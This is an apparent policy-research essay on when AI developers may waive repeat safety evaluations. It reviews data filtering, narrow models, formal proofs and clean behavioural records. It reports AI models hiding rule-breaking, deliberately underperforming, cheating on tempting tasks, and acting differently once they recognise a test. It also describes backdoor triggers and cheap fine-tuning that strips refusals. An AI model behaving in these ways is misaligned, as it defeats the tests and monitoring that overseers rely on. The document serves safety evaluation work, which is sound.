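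Some developers would prefer a limit on training computation, which is easier to measure and hard to dispute. But a fixed limit exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a limit of *L* operations would have to fall to *L*/3ᵗ after *t* years to keep excluding models of the same ability. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would need to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. If it stayed at 10²⁴, it would by then exempt models as capable as those that originally needed 27 times as much computation. Distilling a small model from a large one weakens the limit further, because the small model benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total.

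Score limits hold up better because they measure the result however the developer achieved it, but they also become outdated. More efficient training brings ever smaller models above the early-2024 level, so fewer developers can use the exemption, which is inconvenient but safe. More worryingly, the same score can come to indicate greater danger. A model with poor factual recall was once of little use to an attacker, but its low trivia score matters much less if it has a good search tool and has been trained to use one.

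The argument from low ability is therefore weak on the second check when the trigger is a new technique or tool. Supporting software alone, for example, made GPT-4 Turbo far better at one security task. In its draft, METR partly addresses this by asking developers to try several kinds of supporting software wherever their benchmarks test agents. METR also asks them to forecast how much more training computation would push their models over the limits, and to consult an outside auditor about those forecasts every three to six months. Developers can then plan the full evaluation in advance if their next model will probably cross a limit.

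This argument is good for a model far below every limit, and it covers all subjects at once. It becomes weak when the model is close to the limits, because one round of specialised training could push the model over one.

### Dangerous material left out of training

A developer can argue that a model lacks knowledge of one subject, rather than that it is weak in general. If the training data contained nothing about how to make biological weapons, the model should lack that knowledge, and the developer might skip testing for it.

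In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough published test of this idea on language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword list and, in one version, a small classifier that rechecked the flagged documents. The stricter version, which used only keywords, removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on a version of a biological threат quiz that hid the alternative answers.

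O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on biological text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models in which researchers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored nothing in the filtered models but quickly undid the suppression in the others. The encyclopedia result may matter more for a waiver than the attack does, because most retests fall due after routine updates. A developer should also say when it removed the knowledge. If it did so after training, the model probably still has the knowledge, and the argument fails the first check.

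Filtering was much less effective when the prompt supplied the information. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well when given the passages. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages together.

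O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage doesn't need a model to repeat it. That is fair for a fact stated in an abstract, but less reassuring when a model can read fifty papers and tell a novice which step went wrong. Even when a chatbot has no search tools, users can almost always paste in what they have found. The filter therefore supports a waiver only for tests of what the model knows unaided.

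O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much protection in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing time for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it. The text may be harder to get. The quiz and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and those were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Even if the text is hard to get, a developer that publishes its model's weights can't know who will train the model further, so it can't show that the knowledge will stay missing.

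### Does filtering work on larger models?

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far weaker than commercial ones, and a stronger model might work out the missing facts from the remaining training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) found some evidence to the contrary in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

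Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering and trained models to get worse at medical text while they were still learning everything else. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as one trained only on filtered data. These effects are large, but all of them are for small models, and a model that is bad at predicting medical articles can still be useful to someone who wants medical advice.

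Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from a few phrases left in its English training documents. A filter that catches 99% of 100,000 relevant documents leaves 1,000 behind, which may be enough for a model that learns quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a study that found one implementation of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. It also criticizes developers' model cards for often omitting how much data was removed, and lists as unsolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

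A model card's statement that the developer "filtered hazardous content" does not justify a waiver. A reviewer needs to know what the filter looked for, how much it missed in a hand-checked sample, and whether every later stage of training used the same filter. Later stages matter because a developer may carefully filter the original training data and then add a few thousand expert-written biology answers in an update.

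### Viral data and Evo 2

The best-known use of data exclusion is in Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA. It learned from about 9 trillion DNA base pairs from every branch of life, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as people, animals and plants. Arc Institute's own paper, *Evo 2*, reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When Arc's testers tried to get the model to generate proteins of dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

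Two outside teams later tested whether the gap would last, both using the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect ranking. The model's correlation was 0.034 at first, and further training on viral sequences raised it to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered its training data.

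Wei and colleagues got 0.159 without retraining Evo 2, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity with a small set of measured examples. They conclude that the model already had knowledge relevant to viruses despite the exclusion. If so, the argument fails the first check, because the model learned something about viruses without viral genomes. However, part of the score came from the examples, since the same procedure reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's result with an ordinary language model that had no training on DNA.

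Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained Evo 2 on a set of human viruses, then tested whether it could recognise mutations that help a virus absent from its training data escape antibodies. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the retrained model scored 0.59 and a tool built for the purpose scored 0.8. The original model did no better than guessing. On 12 other such viruses, the retrained model predicted the sequences slightly better than a version trained on viruses of bacteria, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

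Both teams recovered some ability, but not much. Wei and colleagues say the model isn't readily exploitable, and Black and colleagues found that an attacker would do better with an existing specialised tool. These studies don't prove that data exclusion is useless. But a developer seeking a waiver has to show that the capability is absent, and a capability that is weak and partly recoverable doesn't meet that standard.

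Neither team could say how good Evo 2 would have been without the exclusion, because no unfiltered version exists. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, training versions with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. As in Rathi and Radford's work, the effect grew with model size. Further training on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet.

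Maiwald and colleagues also trained a filtered model further on permitted data that contained no viruses. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The filtered model still lagged behind an unfiltered one given the same extra training, so the exclusion still had some effect. But a developer could make this kind of update in good faith, check that the new data contained nothing forbidden, and still restore much of the capability that filtering had removed. The encyclopedia articles in *Deep Ignorance* had no such effect, presumably because they had little to do with biology. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact percentages may not hold up.

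Data exclusion can thus justify a fairly small waiver. If a language model's weights stay on the company's servers, customers can't train it further, and an update used only filtered text from unrelated subjects, the developer could reasonably skip a second round of sessions in which experts probe the model's knowledge of the excluded subject. It should still rerun an automated quiz, which takes little effort and would show if the filter had let relevant text through. Exclusion doesn't justify skipping tests of how the model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests.

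### A narrow domain or output

A weather model takes in temperatures, pressures and winds and returns a forecast of the same quantities. It can't read a request for malware or write a persuasive message, so most tests for severe risks would have nothing to measure. Tests for hacking and manipulation would similarly have nothing to measure in a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. This evidence is unusually easy to check because a reviewer can read the input and output formats without having to trust the developer's account of the training data.

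However, the model itself has to be narrow, not just the use it is sold for. A company may sell a chatbot that only discusses refunds, but if it built the chatbot from a general language model, the general knowledge is still in the weights. A user may get round an instruction to stick to refunds, whereas the weather model's narrowness doesn't depend on a safeguard like that.

Retraining on more data of the same kind leaves a truly narrow model narrow, so the argument does well on the second check. It no longer holds once the developer adds a new kind of output, such as written explanations of the forecast, or uses the model as one part of a larger system. Black and colleagues call the use of one tool's output as another's input the "daisy-chain" problem, because assessing each tool alone can miss what they do together. In a harmless example, Arc Institute researchers combined Evo 2 with separate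 prediction models to design DNA whose more and less accessible stretches spelled "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code. When collaborators inserted the DNA into mouse cells, the measured pattern closely matched the prediction. Evo 2 could write DNA but needed the other models to steer it towards a chosen pattern.

Evo 2 also shows why biological design models are an exception. They are as narrow as weather models, but what they do is close to the dangerous capability itself. Arc Institute reports that its researchers used a version of Evo 2 to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 (under 6%) reproduced and held back the growth of their target bacteria. The virus has just 11 genes and can't infect people. Black and colleagues warn against taking comfort from such low success rates, because misuse tolerates failure far better than medicine does.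 An attacker may need only one design that works.

For the same reason, an average score can mislead. Black and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts poorly on average but has a small chance of producing something new and viable could be more worrying than one that predicts better on average but produces nothing new. They propose "rule-out" evaluations, which would aim to show with sufficient confidence that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how to run them. Maiwald and colleagues add that no benchmark connects a protein model's scores to the risk of real harm.

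The developer of a biological design model can therefore skip the hacking and persuasion tests, but the model's narrowness doesn't justify skipping the biological ones. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations made before release should also account for plausible gains from biological data that others might add. It notes that outsiders can't easily judge those gains when the data are private or held by governments. Similarly, under METR's draft, a weak model loses its exemption if it has had special training on biological data, whatever its scores.

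### No goals and no tools

Some dangers arise only when an AI system acts by itself, such as by copying itself to another server, resisting attempts to shut it down, or carrying out a break-in from start to finish. A developer whose model has no goals or tools might ask to skip the tests for these dangers. The developer would still have to test what people could do with the model's answers, because attackers have their own goals and tools.

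Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) made the most developed proposal for such a model, which they call a "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe an agent as combining intelligence, goals and affordances. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, leave out the goals and restrict the affordances. One part of it would form theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Today's chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio and colleagues fear that both kinds of training can instil goals that nobody intended. They hope that a system trained only to explain observations would have no preferences about what happens next.

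The paper sets out a research plan, so its evidence is mostly theoretical. A developer can't yet point to a finished, highly capable Scientist AI and show that it stayed free of goals. The claim is even harder to support for an ordinary language model, because the developer infers both honesty and the absence of goals from the model's behaviour.

Even a model with no goals of its own can become part of an agent. Someone can write a short program that queries the model for the action that would best achieve some aim, carries out that action, reports the result to the model and repeats. The program provides the goal and the tools, leaving only the intelligence to the model. Anyone can do this with published weights, and customers can do it through a programming interface even if the developer offers no tools. So the argument fails the second check wherever outsiders can connect the model's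 answers to something that acts on them. Developers will often want to add tools too, because tools make a product more useful.

The argument is stronger for closed products that give very limited answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another system's planned action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. If the guardrail is built into a larger product and users never see its answers, they can't easily turn it into an agent.

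Limiting a model's answers is not enough on its own. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one option from over a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A user who can ask a very capable model unlimited questions could therefore extract a plan from single-word replies, if another model helped draw up the options. The developer would also need to control who can ask questions and how many they can ask. With those controls, it could reasonably skip repeating tests for autonomous action after updating the model, but only for that product. If it later offers the same model through an API, it would need to run those tests.

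### Mathematical guarantees

In principle, a proof could replace a test altogether. David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

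The proof may show that an unacceptable effect is very unlikely rather than impossible, for example that its probability is at most one in a million.

A safety proof can support a waiver very well if it covers something other than the AI model. For example, an AI system might control the pumps in a chemical plant, while a simple program checks each command and blocks any that would raise the pressure above a limit. If engineers prove that no command the checker allows can cause excess pressure, the company can replace the AI model as often as it likes without repeating the test for excess pressure, because the proof depends only on the checker, which stays the same. If the proof were about the model's weights, any update would invalidate it and the company would need a new one.

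So far, researchers have proved properties of ordinary software and small neural networks. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of networks with 300 internal units each, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and proved minimum levels of accuracy for ones trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. That is a serious achievement, but it is very far from proving that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters won't help anyone build a weapon.

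Apart from the problem of size, nobody knows how to write "does not help to build a weapon" as a mathematical specification. The same paragraph of chemistry may help one reader and mean nothing to another, so the world model would have to include the reader. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more generally that proofs hold for systems of symbols, while claims about safety concern the physical world, where our rules and measurements are incomplete.

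A defender of the approach can reply that a world model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the side of caution. The engineers at the chemical plant, for example, can assume the worst about every valve. This reply works well for machines with a few known ways to fail, but poorly for a system that talks to millions of people, because no useful answer will pass if the world model allows for everything a reader might do.

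A correct proof may not apply to the real system if its assumptions are false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that fooled image-recognition networks that a verifier had certified as robust. The proofs assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the developer can claim only that the risk is below about 1%. A reviewer should spend most of the available time on the assumptions, since a computer can check the steps of the proof.

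A developer with a sound proof of a property can waive repeat tests of that property. It should keep testing the proof's assumptions, for instance by checking that the pressure sensors still read correctly.

### How wide a waiver each argument supports

The table ranks the five arguments by how much evaluation each would waive if it were sound, from most to least. Mathematical guarantees come last because they cover so little, but they are the strongest of the five where they apply.

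| Argument | Tests a developer might skip | Checks to keep | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow domain or output | Nearly all capability tests for severe risks, except those in the model's own field | A review of the model's inputs, outputs and links to other systems | A new kind of output, a link to other tools, or a field that is itself hazardous, such as biological design |
| Too little general ability | The expensive tests in every field | Cheap general and hazard benchmarks before each release | A score above any limit, specialised training, or better tools and techniques |
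| No goals or tools | Tests of autonomous action, for one closed product | Tests of what people can do with the answers | Anyone connecting the answers to software that acts on them |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Repeated expert questioning about what the model knows unaided, in one subject | An automated quiz and an audit of the filter | Gaps in the filter, further training on related data, or release of the weights |
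| Mathematical guarantee | Repeated tests of the proved property | Tests of the proof's assumptions | A wrong world model, an incomplete specification, or a change to anything that the proof covers |

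## Whether observed behaviour can support a waiver

A developer might also ask for a waiver because its model doesn't misbehave, even though it could. Suppose a model has refused harmful requests, given honest answers and accepted correction in two years of tests and a hundred million conversations. Hospitals trust surgeons with much shorter records, everyone expects the model to pass another round of tests, and running them would take experts away from newer models.

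Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a careful version of this argument for Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that the company's earlier models were not good enough at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably across so much use. Someone would probably have noticed signs of such goals, and nobody did. Anthropic's way of building models therefore seems to produce ones without dangerous goals, which is some evidence about the next model too. Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was further ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been of their predecessors.

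This argument is better than counting days without misconduct, because it explains why misconduct would have come to light. But a developer can use it only until models become good at concealment, because a clean record then no longer shows that there was nothing to find.

### Proven in use

Safety engineers have used good operating records as evidence of safety for decades. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, a manufacturer can argue that a component is "proven in use" and skip some of the work that a new design would need. The manufacturer must show that the component is unchanged, that the conditions of use are the same, and that its records would include any relevant failure.

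Software that works well under one set of conditions can fail under another. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, and one number became too large for the software to store. In June 1996 the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight.

An AI model can meet the condition about changes if its developer freezes the weights and the standing instructions, filters and tools around the model. The conditions of use are harder to keep the same. Some early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions during long working sessions on networked computers. Anthropic admits in the model's system card that it struggled to imitate such sessions in its automated tests, and that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first used them inside the company.

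Complete records are even harder to get. A user who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to report, unlike a driver whose brakes fail, and someone who gets help with a weapon has good reason not to report it. In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its programming tool, and none by the final version. A record based on user complaints would probably have missed all of them.

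### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A developer that has seen no misbehaviour in *n* conversations can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that *r* is below 3/*n*.

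| Failure rate the developer wants to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need 4.7 million trials for the last row.

Most safety tests are far smaller than this. A model that behaved perfectly in all 1,160 conversations of Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.1 could still misbehave as often as about once in 390 conversations. Those conversations came from only 290 starting scenarios, and conversations with the same start tend to go similarly. If each scenario counts as one trial, the model could misbehave as often as about once in 100. At the rate of cover-ups Anthropic found, a test of 5,000 conversations drawn from ordinary programming work would have had less than a 1% chance of including one.

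Aviation engineers want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the same rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can establish such rates by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. On that reasoning, six months without a failure are a poor basis for waiving a test for the next twelve.

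AI developers can collect evidence faster than aircraft makers, because a popular model can have three million conversations in a day. These conversations can support a low bound on the failure rate only if the developer can tell which ones went wrong. If it notices a fraction *s* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *s*). With a monitor that catches one failure in ten, the developer needs 30 million conversations with no detected failures to claim a rate below one in a million. It also has to estimate *s*, which is difficult for kinds of failure it has never seen.

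The rule also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for accidental mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, but not for misuse, because attackers search for requests that work and then repeat or share them. A model that refused 99.9999% of last year's harmful requests could still comply every time with one that someone invents later.

### Updates can change conduct

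A model's record of good behaviour applies only to the weights that produced it. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that they had broken down the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data, which is closer to a routine update, also weakened refusals, though not as much.

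An update in one subject can also change a model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers recommended that AI enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The code was just as insecure in both cases, so a reviewer who checked only the code the model was trained to write could not have predicted the difference.

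In its risk update, Anthropic warns of a related problem, where each training example looks harmless but together they teach the model a bad habit. For example, too many or too few refusals in the training data can change how the model behaves elsewhere. A developer therefore can't vouch for a model update just by reading its training data.

On the other side, Anthropic has deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Most updates probably leave most of a model's behaviour largely unchanged. But Anthropic did this work on Claude Sonnet 4, and cautions that the result may not hold for a much more capable model.

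Comparisons between successive models also give mixed results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour, but better than most earlier Claude models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) and more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusals as a result, which it could do because it had tested them instead of relying on the old model's record.

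### Conditions that no test contains

A model may also behave well in every test because none contains the condition that makes it misbehave. In the experiment with insecure code, Betley and colleagues trained one version to misbehave only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Without the phrase, it almost never gave a misaligned answer, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

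In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that more testing doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw. They showed how a dishonest developer could build a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that misbehaves only on inputs carrying a kind of secret signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key could find such an input in any practical amount of time. For some simple kinds of model, the researchers could hide the flaw even from people who examined the weights.

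The theorem describes deliberate sabotage, and there is no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden. Still, it rules out the general claim that enough testing will always find bad behaviour. It is also directly relevant to models that a developer gets from someone else and to training data that an outsider may have tampered with. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out such tampering.

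In an experiment closer to normal practice, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after someone had used it across several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed this behaviour, although its monitoring of the model in use detected it. The audit had found the misaligned models in three earlier exercises of this kind. Four exercises are too few to calculate a reliable catch rate, but the miss shows that a competent audit can pass a model that would do harm in ordinary work.

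Anthropic distinguishes a consistent harmful aim from harmful behaviour that appears only in rare situations. A consistent aim affects what a model does in many situations, so a broad audit has many chances to reveal it. If the harmful behaviour is confined to rare situations, the model may really be safe everywhere else and pass nearly every test. Good audit results are therefore better evidence against a consistent harmful aim, which Anthropic considers the more dangerous of the two. They are much weaker evidence of what will happen when a customer connects a new tool.

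A model could also misbehave so rarely that a test would probably miss it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably couldn't take an action at a chosen low rate under realistic conditions, but it had to infer this from an artificial task.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a large and varied set of tests can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns in automated audits, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the awareness did not appear in the model's written output. In about 2,700 turns of real work inside the company, the rate was about 0.3%.

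For later models, Anthropic has published the share of audit conversations in which awareness of being tested appeared to affect something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures measure something different from those for Mythos Preview, so they aren't comparable. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and a reviewer would need to know both.

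*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ability also seems to be growing. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last, so a model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not. A developer that gives both models the same conduct test may then be comparing the older model's ordinary behaviour with the newer model's behaviour when it has detected the test.

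In some experiments, models behave better when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed the signs of test awareness inside an early version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of Opus 4.6.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether the models respected warnings they came across during a task. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

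The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation with an experiment. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test situations matched real ones only approximately, and the sample of six models was small.

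A smaller experiment suggests that two versions of one product can respond differently to being told that a task is part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very rarely on a wider set of tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed to do so. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect when OpenAI's bare announcement of a test did not.

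A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by taking a fixed amount off every score. Ignoring the tests that the model recognised would leave the developer with the least evidence about the situations that matter most, because those tests are not a random sample. For Mythos Preview, they were especially common in scenarios about shutting the model down, giving it wide freedom in high-stakes work, or letting it discover wrongdoing, although Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's scores on these scenarios. The smaller number of tests would be tolerable in itself. If the model recognised 43% of 1,160 conversations, about 660 would remain, and the bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.26% to 0.45%.

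Outside testers face the same difficulty and have less time. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model because it saw so much evaluation awareness that it couldn't reach a conclusion in the time available. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind took a calmer view, arguing that artificial tests share recognisable features that models can be expected to pick up on. That may well be the right explanation, but it doesn't make the old results any easier to use.

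Observing a model in real use is the best remedy for misleading test results, since the model is not being tested. Anthropic treats monitored use inside the company as its main protection against such results. It acknowledges that this use is less varied and less hostile than its audits, so it provides little evidence about extreme situations. A developer that wants to rely on observed behaviour should report test results and real-use results side by side, and explain any gap between them.

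### Better conduct and higher risk

Even if a developer could measure conduct perfectly, a better-behaved model might still be more dangerous. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on nearly every measure, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up harder climbs.

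Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model does serious damage in 1 task out of 10,000, that people give it a million tasks a year, and that each failure costs $1,000. The yearly loss is $100,000. The model's successor fails in 1 task out of 100,000, but people give it five million tasks a year and more powerful tools, which raise the cost of each failure to $20,000. The yearly loss is now $1 million, although the failure rate is 90% lower.

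Anthropic gives three reasons why this can happen. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. It often solves problems in ways that its users find harder to follow, so they are less likely to notice when something is wrong. And because it is usually reliable, people supervise it less and let it do more. Anthropic's staff, for example, came to use Mythos Preview more broadly than earlier models, often with more access and less human involvement.

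This last reason is a problem for any waiver based on conduct. After seeing a good record, people relax the supervision under which the model produced it, which changes the conditions of use. A developer that relies on the record should therefore list the permissions and level of supervision that applied at the time, and stop relying on the record if either changes.

### What behaviour can support

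Some observed behaviour is good evidence for a waiver. For example, if a model fails at a task despite strong elicitation, that suggests it can't do the task. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, some with safety training and some without. Different versions were strongest in different fields, so the company counted the highest score any of them achieved. A developer that tested only the final version might have mistaken ordinary variation for a lack of ability.

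Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions needed to conclude from a failed test that a model can't cause a harm. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, any model able to cause the harm must also be able to do the test task, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no current way to justify the third assumption for a model acting by itself, because the model might deliberately underperform or have abilities that the testers don't know how to bring out.

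Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, seems to be rare so far. Anthropic's check of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, but the company conceded that a subtle form could easily go undetected. In one test, Mythos Preview chose a worse answer than it could have given, to look less suspicious. As an easy check, thezvi suggests comparing a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones. If a model has improved at ordinary biology but not at hazardous biology, the developer should find out why before concluding from the low score that the model lacks the ability.

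At most, good conduct in earlier tests can justify a shorter conduct test if the model, its tools and its users are the same as before. Repeating old scenarios on unchanged weights mostly measures random variation, so the developer could rerun a small sample of them to check that nothing in the product has changed, and use the time saved to test new scenarios. With 300 trials without a failure, it could rule out a failure rate above about 1%, which is adequate for rudeness or careless mistakes but not for severe harm. The developer shouldn't shorten jailbreak tests in this way, because attackers keep developing new jailbreaks even if the model stays the same.

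A model's good conduct can't justify skipping a capability evaluation. The evaluation is meant to show what could happen if that good conduct failed, so assuming good conduct in order to skip it would be circular. For the same reason, a developer can't assume the model is honest and accept its statement that it is unable to do something instead of testing it.

### Testing before or after safeguards

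People disagree about whether developers need to test both a model's abilities without safeguards and its behaviour with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue for both in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). They gave four commercial models multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry to estimate the models' knowledge, then 39 open questions to see how often the models would comply with dangerous requests.

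| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

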